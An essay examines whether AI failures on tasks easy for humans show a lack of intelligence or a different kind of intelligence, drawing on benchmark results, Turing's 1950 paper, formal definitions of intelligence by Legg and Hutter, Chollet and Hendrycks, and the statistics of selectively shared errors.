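# Fair comparison of human and machine intelligence: do AI failures show a deficiency or a difference?

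## The dispute over AI failures and the terms it uses

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems can solve some problems that almost no one can, but they fail at some tasks that almost everyone finds easy. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what these failures show. Some take them as evidence that AI is not intelligent, or is less intelligent than its successes suggest. Others reply that people also fail many tests, or that a machine can be intelligent in a non-human way.

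Two publications from one week in November 2026 illustrate the contrast. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026), published on 23 November, gives a method for finding the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point of a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month, in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", that the three researchers credited the main ideas to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra ("entirely generated by AI") and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

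The next day Google released an exam of easy questions, which Kelly (2026) announced in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but multiple models from different companies get it wrong, according to Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the network method, did best of the 18 models in their main comparison but still got some of these easy questions wrong. It was correct on 97.8% of its single tries. The exam groups its questions into families of four close variants, and Astra had a 92.4% chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each.

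### Language models, benchmarks and scores

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. During training, a second program adjusts the numbers after each prediction to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Companies then train the model further to hold a conversation, follow instructions or write code, and many models now also accept pictures. Developers don't program these abilities individually, so people learn what a model can do largely by testing it.

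The usual test for an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. The score is normally the share of items the model gets right. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), gives the example of GSM-8K, a collection of more than eight thousand primary-school arithmetic word problems.

It takes several steps to get from that share to a statement about intelligence, and news reports tend to run them together. First, someone treats the items as a fair sample of an ability, so that a high score on word problems becomes "can do elementary mathematics". Next, they compare the score with a human baseline, meaning the human score together with the people and conditions that produced it, and conclude that the model is "better than people at elementary mathematics". Finally, they count the ability as a part of intelligence. Any of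 these steps can be wrong even if the others are right. Mitchell objects that claims about AI surpassing humans rest on benchmarks rather than long observation in real settings. She adds that exams written for people rest on the unstated assumption that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) states more bluntly that benchmarks measure "task performance, not intelligence".

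Critics of AI reason in a similar way but reach the opposite conclusion. They offer a counterexample, a task on which an AI system fails, as evidence against a claim about its intelligence. They infer from the miscounted mugs that the system lacks an ability, and from the missing ability that it lacks intelligence. Many such examples first appear on social media. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared posts showing elementary errors, and one of their requirements for a question, which they named "Shock Value", was that a failure should look absurd.

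### Three arguments

The deficiency claim is the claim that AI failures on tasks easy for humans show that AI lacks intelligence or has less of it. Laid out as an argument it runs:

1. An AI system fails a task that almost every person can do.
2. Anything with the intelligence that people credit to the system would succeed at that task.
3. So the system lacks that intelligence, or has less of it than people suppose.

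Nearly everything depends on the second line. Anyone who asserts it has to show that the system failed because it lacked an ability, and that this ability is part of intelligence. The mugs are weak evidence for both points. A blind person couldn't answer the question either, and nobody would consider that person less intelligent for it. When Kelly and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers by cause, it classified about 73% as errors of visual perception. Better evidence for a deficiency comes from the roughly 8% of wrong answers in which a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition has changed looks much more like not thinking. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, making the general charge: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

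The difference claim is the claim that such failures show only that AI's intelligence is of another form:

1. An AI system fails at tasks that people find easy and succeeds at tasks that people find hard.
2. How easy a task is for people depends on how human minds work, and not just on how much intelligence the task takes.
3. So the failures show only that the system's intelligence is of another form.

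There is good evidence for the first line of argument. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 types of question and found a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies, where −1 would mean the orders of difficulty were exactly reversed. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found among the easiest. The researchers had written all the questions to make models fail and scored people and models on different sets of questions, so only the order of the types is meaningful. Researchers call a set of abilities jagged when it combines great strengths with weaknesses that a human with those strengths would not have. Mitchell speaks of "alien intelligence", according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and the philosophers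 Chilson and Schwitzgebel of "strange intelligence".

None of this yet shows that AI failures reflect only a difference. A reversed order of difficulty, in which models fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, proves that models and people are unlike. A defender of the difference claim must also show that models lack nothing intelligence requires, and that whatever produces their successes deserves to be called intelligence. Mitchell, who strongly insists that models and people are unlike, treats this as a reason to be wary of trusting the systems.

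The parity argument is the argument that a failure cannot count against AI if humans who count as intelligent fail in comparable ways:

1. An AI system fails a task.
2. People who count as intelligent fail the same task, or comparable ones.
3. Nobody concludes that those people lack intelligence.
4. So the system's failure does not show that it lacks intelligence either.

Humanity's First Exam reports results that are awkward for people who mock AI models for their mistakes. People working alone with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the main questions correctly, a lower score than Astra's. On one candidate question, about an event that never happened, three of the four people asked named a real treaty. They accepted a false premise, a mistake for which critics also fault models.

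The claim that human and AI errors are comparable needs proof, because two wrong answers can have quite different causes. One sign of the cause is whether the error recurs when the question is asked again. Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions, so its errors nearly always recurred. This does not look like a lapse of attention, but Kelly and colleagues asked each person only once, and human errors might have recurred too.

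Even a complete parity argument only removes evidence against a system's intelligence and provides no evidence that the system is intelligent. Most people cannot write a good sonnet, so a pocket calculator's inability to write one does not count against its intelligence, but nobody would conclude that the calculator is intelligent.

An AI failure can show both a difference and a deficiency, though people often argue as though they had to choose between the two. Someone who learned French entirely from law reports would know terms that few people in Paris have met, but she could not order breakfast. Her French would be both unusual and incomplete. The two claims conflict only because the difference claim, as defined above, contains the word "only". Without that word, a model's miscounting can be both a sign of an unfamiliar sort of mind and a shortcoming of that mind.

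### Turing's remarks of 1950

All three lines of argument are older than language models. The mathematician Alan Turing set out versions of them in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed the Turing test. In the test, which he called the "imitation game", an interrogator puts typed questions to two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing chose typed messages partly for fairness, because he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

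Turing then raised an objection to his own test. A man who tried to pass himself off as a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine might lose the game because it does something that "ought to be described as thinking but which is very different" from human thinking. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. That is reasonable when a machine succeeds, since success counts in its favour. But when a machine fails, the game doesn't show whether it thinks badly or just differently. The present dispute is about failures, so Turing's reply does not help resolve it.

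Turing's section "Arguments from Various Disabilities" responds to opponents who grant that machines can do everything he has mentioned but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, doing something really new, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He complained that opponents usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising carelessly. People had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits came simply from small storage capacity.

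The warning still applies to anyone who infers from one model's failure what machines in general cannot do. On Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 got 84.5% of single attempts right, against Astra's 97.8%. Part of that gap arises because Kelly and colleagues selected the questions using the errors of a panel of models that included GPT-5.5. But a type of failure that persists across generations of models is better evidence for the critics than a single error, and Mitchell maintains that the puzzling failures "have not gone away".

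Critics today point to the mistakes machines make, but one item on Turing's 1950 list was the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. Some of his contemporaries held this view and argued that an interrogator could therefore identify a machine by its unfailing accuracy at arithmetic. Turing answered that a machine built for the game would make errors on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the player adds 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and replies 105621, although the correct sum is 105721.

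The parity argument appears in Turing's answer to what he called the mathematical objection. Results in logic, including Gödel's theorem, imply that for any machine of the relevant kind there are questions it must answer wrongly or not at all. Some people concluded from this that the human mind is superior to machines. Turing replied that "we too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to take much pleasure in a machine's errors. He did not offer human fallibility as proof that machines think. He added that a person who outdoes one machine on a question has outdone only that machine, and that another machine might be able to answer it.

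### Moving standards and over-read successes

Defenders of AI often complain that critics move the standard as soon as a machine meets it. Turing noticed a similar reaction. When someone describes a method by which a machine could do a task, critics are unimpressed, because the method must be mechanical and so seems "really rather base".

Benchmark makers openly acknowledge that they change their tests as models improve. The Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a large group of contributors built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, because models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). According to the University of Sydney's account (2026), they first tried every question on leading models and removed any that a model could answer. The best early score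 in that account, 8% for OpenAI's o1 in early 2025, was therefore low by design. Kelly and colleagues looked instead at tasks that are easy for people, but they also call their standard "a moving target" and expect it to include tasks that are hard for people.

Engineers are not being dishonest when they replace a test that every system passes, since it no longer tells systems apart. But a low score on the new test does not by itself show a lack of intelligence, because a benchmark built from questions that current models get wrong would give low scores at launch however capable the models were.

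Labels also shift, through marketing as well as criticism. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) responds to an article in *Nature* in which Chen and colleagues argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to the post, sellers had applied "AI" to every sort of machine learning, so people needed the newer term "artificial general intelligence" for the original ambition.

Whether a critic has cheated depends on what the critic said beforehand. Someone who once held that only an intelligent being could pass the bar exam, and who changes their mind on the day a model passes it, owes an explanation. Sometimes there is a good one, because the model may have passed in a way that the examiners never had to guard against. The opposite complaint is that AI's admirers read too much into each success. Mitchell recalls that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published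 before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. She also lists failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but ten years later there is a shortage of them. These forecasts are weaker evidence than the programming scores. They show that people misjudged how test results would carry over to whole jobs, but they don't show what the systems could do on the tests.

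Memorisation is also a poor explanation for the newest successes. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave single agents running Astra sets of open problems from public collections. For ten of these problems, nine years of work with commercial solvers and human-designed algorithms had failed to find or prove the best solution. The agents beat the human-designed software, running for about half an hour on average. They could search the internet, and the best solutions to a small number of the problems were already in the literature, so a sceptic may want to exclude those. The rest had no published answer to copy, and neither did the problem solved by the network method of Khanna, Putterman and Song. A sceptic can still object to inferring general ability from such results. We could safely assume that a person who had found the network method can count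 coffee mugs, but we can't safely assume the same of a language model.

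## Definitions of intelligence that cover both humans and machines

How much we should mark down a language model for miscounting coffee mugs depends on what intelligence is, and nobody has settled that. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) recount in *Defining intelligence* that when two psychologists asked two dozen experts for a definition in 1986, they got two dozen different answers. Most definitions cover only people. The few that also cover machines differ widely in how much weight they give to a failure at an easy task. We can compare them using the example of a model that answers "five" when asked to count the four mugs in the picture from Humanity's First Exam.

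### Success at goals across environments

The best-known mathematical definition is in *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007). They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and summarized what these had in common by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many will land heads. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, but if the coins were biased, a good player would notice after some rounds and change the guess.

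They then wrote the sentence as an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the score, which they call universal intelligence.
- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward in view of the same history.
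- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

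The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though a longer formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter give simple environments the most weight to reward agents for reasoning this way.

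The weights determine how much a failure can lower an agent's score. An environment with K = 20 has a weight of 2^(−20), or 1 in 1,048,576. Since V cannot exceed 1, an agent that fails there completely loses at most about one millionth of a point. An environment with K = 3 has a weight of one eighth, so failing there completely can lower the score as much as failing completely in 131,072 environments with K = 20.

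"Simple" in this sense has little to do with what people find easy. One of the simplest environments in the paper rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the perfect strategy is to alternate between up and down. An agent that never learns such a pattern loses a lot of its score. But if no program shorter than 100,000 bits could reproduce the photograph of coffee mugs, an environment built around it would have a weight with some thirty thousand zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. The model's miscount would barely lower its score. People find the picture easy because much of the human brain is set up to process input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Anyone who accepts their definition has a strong reason to accept the second premise of the difference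 claim, that a task's ease for people depends on how human minds work.

The discount applies to successes as well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among countless others. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) presents the discount as a bias, since almost all environments have a complexity above 100 but an agent's score depends almost completely on those at 100 or below. Someone who thinks intelligence shows mainly in complicated situations will find that hard to accept. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

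A more familiar objection is that K is not computable. No program can find the shortest description of every object, so nobody can calculate an agent's score. Legg and Hutter accept this but reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can rule out every regularity. A tester could still generate random environments, run the agent in them and weight the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) takes up that task. Legg and Hutter's reply seems fair to me, though limited.

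The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the machine that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that switching machines could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

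Eight years later, Hutter himself helped show how heavily the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any computable agent, however foolish, and construct a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment where any departure from that agent's behaviour brings zero reward forever. On that machine, the foolish agent scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Miscounting the mugs therefore lowers the score only slightly on some reference machines, and a critic who wanted mugs to matter could choose a machine on which a very short program describes them.

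### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) argues that scoring success is a mistake. Developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and the skill then reveals little about the system. For example, nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it through a general ability that is useful for many other things. A chess program need not have any such ability. This is why finding the network method would be a reason to trust a person's counting but not a model's.

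Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills across a chosen range of tasks. The measure allows for what the system had built in at the start (its priors), how much experience it needed, and how far the test went beyond the practice (the generalization difficulty). Leaving aside some averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes:

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

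The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over the tasks in the scope. Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that solution present in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, including repeats of information that a slow learner has to see again. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the untrained system nor the simplest rule that solves the practice cases supplies. If that rule works unchanged in the test, this share is zero, and even a perfect result contributes nothing.

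Suppose that two systems start with a fifth of the solution built in and reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience worth 0.3, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has to see much of the same information repeatedly, so its experience totals 1.8 and its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. The faster learner scores four times as high, even though both end up equally skilled.

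Failure on a new, easily learned task is therefore strong evidence that a system learns inefficiently. Neither people nor machines can have acquired the skill in advance, and people learn it from the same few examples that the system gets. Chollet built a set of puzzles to test this kind of learning, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. The puzzles presuppose only knowledge that he considers innate in people, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. A later version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and compares them with a human baseline.

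Counting the mugs is a poorer test. Counting is hardly new to a model trained on a vast number of pictures, and Chollet defines skill as an average over all possible test situations, so one wrong answer barely changes it. Miscounting in many pictures would count more against a model, since its skill would still be low after an enormous amount of experience. Chollet also sets conditions for comparing a machine with a person. Both must be able to learn the tasks and reach a fixed level of skill, and their prior knowledge must be similar. Only then does it make sense to ask which of them needed less experience. By this standard, neither Astra's higher score than people on Humanity's First Exam nor any single question on which people beat Astra is a comparison of intelligence.

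One can reply that a slow learner may be no less able once it has finished learning. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The quick agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by about 900 to 936 after 1,000. They also point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

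The rat example concerns computing resources, though, while Chollet's formula concerns information. Legg and Hutter agree that an intelligent agent learns quickly from past data, and say that their own measure tests for this. The example of the two agents is stronger. An employer who needs one job done for years would do better to hire the slow learner, but learning speed matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how a system will cope with an unfamiliar task next week. Failure on a new task is therefore good evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar tasks in the near future, but poor evidence of what it can do after long training.

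Efficiency is also harder to measure than the formula suggests. Kanaya and Magine (2024), in *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations of General Intelligence?*, note that people work with far less memory, computing power and training data than machines, and that there is no clear way to adjust for this. People also start with brains and senses shaped by evolution, which are hard to quantify as priors. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that ARC systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, but that figure is based on cost, which is easier to measure than Chollet's bits of relevant information.

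Other critics think Chollet's definition is too narrow. Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of many parts of human intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzles may measure only skill at those puzzles. Chollet wants a definition that is useful to researchers and does not claim that his is the only correct one.

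### The general factor and lists of abilities

Psychologists who test people usually begin with the scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical method called factor analysis can express what their scores share as a single quantity. Charles Spearman proposed this quantity, the general factor or *g*, in 1904. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes how Louis Thurstone later argued for seven separate abilities, and how Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which depends little on prior knowledge, from crystallized ability, which depends on it heavily, as in a vocabulary test.

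The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines these ideas in three levels, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version with 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, and more than 80 narrow ones.

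Chollet compares the general factor with physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, and one could extract a general fitness factor from them. This would not mean that a fit person could handle any physical task, including surviving on the surface of Venus.

Because people's test scores correlate, an adult who cannot count four mugs in a clear picture may well have trouble with other things. But that inference rests on data about people, and whether AI systems' scores correlate in the same way is a separate question. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the research on human scores. Legg and Hutter point out that human tests also assume the candidate is not just a collection of special routines for answering test questions, which is safe to assume of a person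 or even an ape, but not of a computer.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of human mental abilities into a standard for machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and counts a total of 100 as AGI. It tests the narrow abilities within each broad one with tasks adapted from human tests.

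| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These numbers are more than a year old, and the project's official site has none for later models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

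The sub-scores show how much particular failures lower the total. GPT-4 got nothing for working with letters, where the sample question is to find the letter missing from "do_r". Such mistakes look absurd, but GPT-4 lost only one point for them. GPT-5 lost one point because it could not infer unstated sorting rules from feedback, an ability close to what Chollet means by intelligence. It lost ten because it could not store new memories over the long term, a failure people rarely share screenshots of. Counting the people in a picture is a sample task for visual processing, where perception as a whole is worth four points. A model that was generally bad at counting mugs could therefore lose a few points at most, and might lose none for a single miscount.

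When scores for separate abilities are added up, strength in mathematics can make up for a missing memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead takes general intelligence to be "coherent sufficiency" across abilities, on the ground that a person with an extreme deficit in one ability usually functions badly overall. Its scoring method varies how heavily weak abilities pull down the total. One option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would then reduce its total from 57 to 0. Both methods use the same test results, so further testing of GPT-5 could not show which total is right. Choosing between the methods requires an argument about whether general intelligence can survive the complete loss of an ability.

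The list also involves choices. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors, but they kept hearing. A deaf professor would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing without being any less intelligent. Legg and Hutter recount that David Wechsler added non-verbal problems to his intelligence tests because verbal ones put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage. He changed the test because he was confident that it was at fault. People have much less basis for such confidence when a machine does badly.

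Gignac and Szodorai, who also work in the psychometric tradition, would exclude many test results from any total score. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that uses computational algorithms. They classify success on tasks one has studied or trained for as achievement, or as expertise if the level is high. In a proper intelligence test, candidates should have had no exposure to the task and ideally no idea what type of question to expect.

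The words "maximal" and "novel" in this definition make the miscount weaker evidence against intelligence. A maximal capacity is not measured by one poor performance, and failing at a task as familiar as counting is mainly evidence of poor achievement. The requirement of novelty also makes it harder to credit successes to intelligence. In early 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence favoured artificial achievement and expertise over artificial intelligence. The network method that Astra largely produced this November is harder to classify as achievement, because no one had a solution for Astra to learn.

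### Likeness to humans

Many people define intelligence more loosely, by reference to humans. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the field in 1968 as making machines do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans". Gignac and Szodorai call the common version of this definition circular, since it leaves human intelligence undefined. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) similarly complain in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that people often define human intelligence "by pointing", as whatever most humans have.

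Minsky's definition is favorable to machines. If counting mugs and finding a network method would both require intelligence in a person, a model that does only the harder of the two has still done something that requires intelligence. Defining intelligence as the human set of abilities is unfavorable to machines, because any departure from that set is then a deficiency. Miscounting the mugs would be a full deficiency, since most people would count them correctly.

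The objection to such a definition is that it makes the deficiency claim true by stipulation, whatever the experiments find. Unusual strengths can even count against a candidate. Legg and Hutter describe a human who failed a Turing test because, as a judge explained, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

A definition can just as easily favor the claim that AI failures show a difference. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a "pluralist" view that intelligence consists of many capacities, each tied to its own setting, which no common scale can measure. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking distance and direction, which works well in open desert but would fail in a forest. Pluralists tend to see an AI failure as a mismatch between system and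 task, while "realists", who believe in one universal capacity, tend to see an engineering problem. But Oldenburg and colleagues concede that if every strategy that works in its setting is intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. It would then be true by definition that an AI model, like the ant, is different rather than deficient.

A human standard need not be arbitrary, however. Anthropocentric bias means judging machines by human standards without a reason why they apply, and Chollet gives one. He argues that a measure of intelligence always needs a range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range researchers can currently assess in a meaningful way. He does not think human minds are general in any absolute sense. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they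 do worse than a computer following one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest remaining point. On Chollet's view, a machine that fails at human tasks does fall short, but only of the intelligence suited to those tasks, and a defender of the difference claim could accept that.

For the model that answered "five", the definitions lead to these verdicts:

| Definition | Weight of the miscount | What would weigh more |
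|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: success at goals across environments | Practically none on an ordinary reference machine, because describing the picture takes a very long program | Failure in an environment with a very short description |
| Chollet: efficiency at learning | Little, because counting is well practised and one error barely changes average skill | Failure to learn a new task from the few examples that people need |
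| Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult | None or very little, because perception as a whole is worth four points in 100 | The complete lack of a broad ability, such as long-term memory storage |
| Gignac and Szodorai: maximal capacity for novel goals | Little, because the task is familiar and one failure does not set the maximum | Failure on a new kind of task under the best conditions |
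| Likeness to humans, defined by pointing | Full, because most people answer correctly | Any larger departure from what people do |

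## What a single failure proves, and how examples are chosen

Under most of the definitions above, a single miscount matters little, yet critics of AI argue mainly from single failures. One failure can refute a claim only if the claim rules out that failure.

The claim "This system never miscounts" rules out every miscount, so one miscounted picture of four mugs refutes it. "This system has mastered counting small groups of objects" is a little harder to refute, because people who have mastered a skill still slip. A pianist who knows a sonata well sometimes hits a wrong note, but one who plays the same wrong note in the same bar every evening has not learned that bar. Likewise, a model that miscounts the same clear picture on every try has not mastered counting. Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam nearly always recurred in this way. "This system counts correctly 99% of the time" allows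 for failures, so only a tally of right and wrong answers could refute it.

The claim that this system has general intelligence is consistent with its miscounting the mugs. To conclude from the miscount that the system lacks general intelligence, a critic has to assume that anything with general intelligence would count them correctly. That assumption is the second premise of the deficiency claim, and the photograph does not support it.

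The same logic applies to successes. Turing's opponents held that no machine would ever do X. A single success refutes that claim, however often other machines fail, but it does not show that the successful machine does X reliably.

### Meyer's challenge

In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* (2026), the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer tries to put the burden of proof on the critics. He argues that AI systems show very strong signs of intelligence, so we may adopt the hypothesis that they are intelligent until someone falsifies it. Individual mistakes "prove nothing", in his view, because intelligent people make them too. Voltaire mocked the idea that fossils were the remains of ancient animals in at least four texts, and thought travellers had left the shells behind after picnics. Newton risked blindness by putting a needle in his eye for an experiment. Meyer therefore asks for a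 "clear experiment", with defined criteria, "at which humans succeed and tools fail".

People found counting objects among the easiest tasks on Humanity's First Exam, and the models were weak at it. Even if a careful experiment showed that nearly all people succeed at such a task and every current model fails, it would not refute Meyer's hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't predict that the models would succeed. Meyer says that AI, if intelligent, is intelligent "in a different way from us", and he compares critics to someone who denies that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings. He could make the same comparison if critics cited a failure to count objects.

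A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any person can, but nobody concludes from this that people are unintelligent. Similarly, an experiment of the kind Meyer wants could at most show that the systems lack a particular ability. No experiment on the systems can determine whether intelligence requires that ability.

Meyer's examples of Voltaire and Newton are a version of the parity argument, and they work because we have ample independent evidence that both men were intelligent. He is right that a stupid mistake does not cancel a good record. For an AI system, however, the two sides disagree about how strong the other evidence of intelligence is, so that evidence still has to be assessed.

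### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a system answers 99.5% of questions correctly, and that 10,000 people each ask it one unrelated question. It will give about 50 wrong answers. The chance that it gives none is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 6 × 10²¹. If only one wrong answer in fifty is absurd enough for people to share, there will still be about one such answer for every 10,000 questions, or a hundred for every million.

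Someone may be unsure whether a system is right 90% or 99.5% of the time. If they hear only that it has failed, they should stay unsure, because it would fail at least once at either accuracy. The table compares this kind of evidence with a random sample of 300 questions.

| Share of questions the system gets right | Expected failures in 10,000 questions | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 | Chance of no failure in a random 300 |
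|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | Practically certain | About 1 in 50 trillion |
| 99% | 100 | Practically certain | 4.9% |
| 99.5% | 50 | Practically certain | 22% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 63% | 97% |

The last column is far more informative. A system with a 1% error rate would answer 300 random questions without a mistake only 4.9% of the time, and a worse system would do so less often. So if a system makes no mistakes on 300 random questions, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n random trials without a failure is about 3/n.

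The limit applies only to the pool from which the tester drew the items, so a result on 300 arithmetic problems can't be used to estimate the error rate on photographs of mugs. Even an error rate of 1% means a hundred failures in 10,000 questions, so a system could pass this test and still produce enough failures for critics to share screenshots of them for years.

How someone found a failure therefore matters more than how silly it looks. A wrong answer to one randomly chosen question is real evidence about a system's reliability, because a system that is right half the time is a hundred times more likely to fail that question than one that is right 99.5% of the time. The same wrong answer is almost no evidence if someone picked it as the worst of 10,000 answers.

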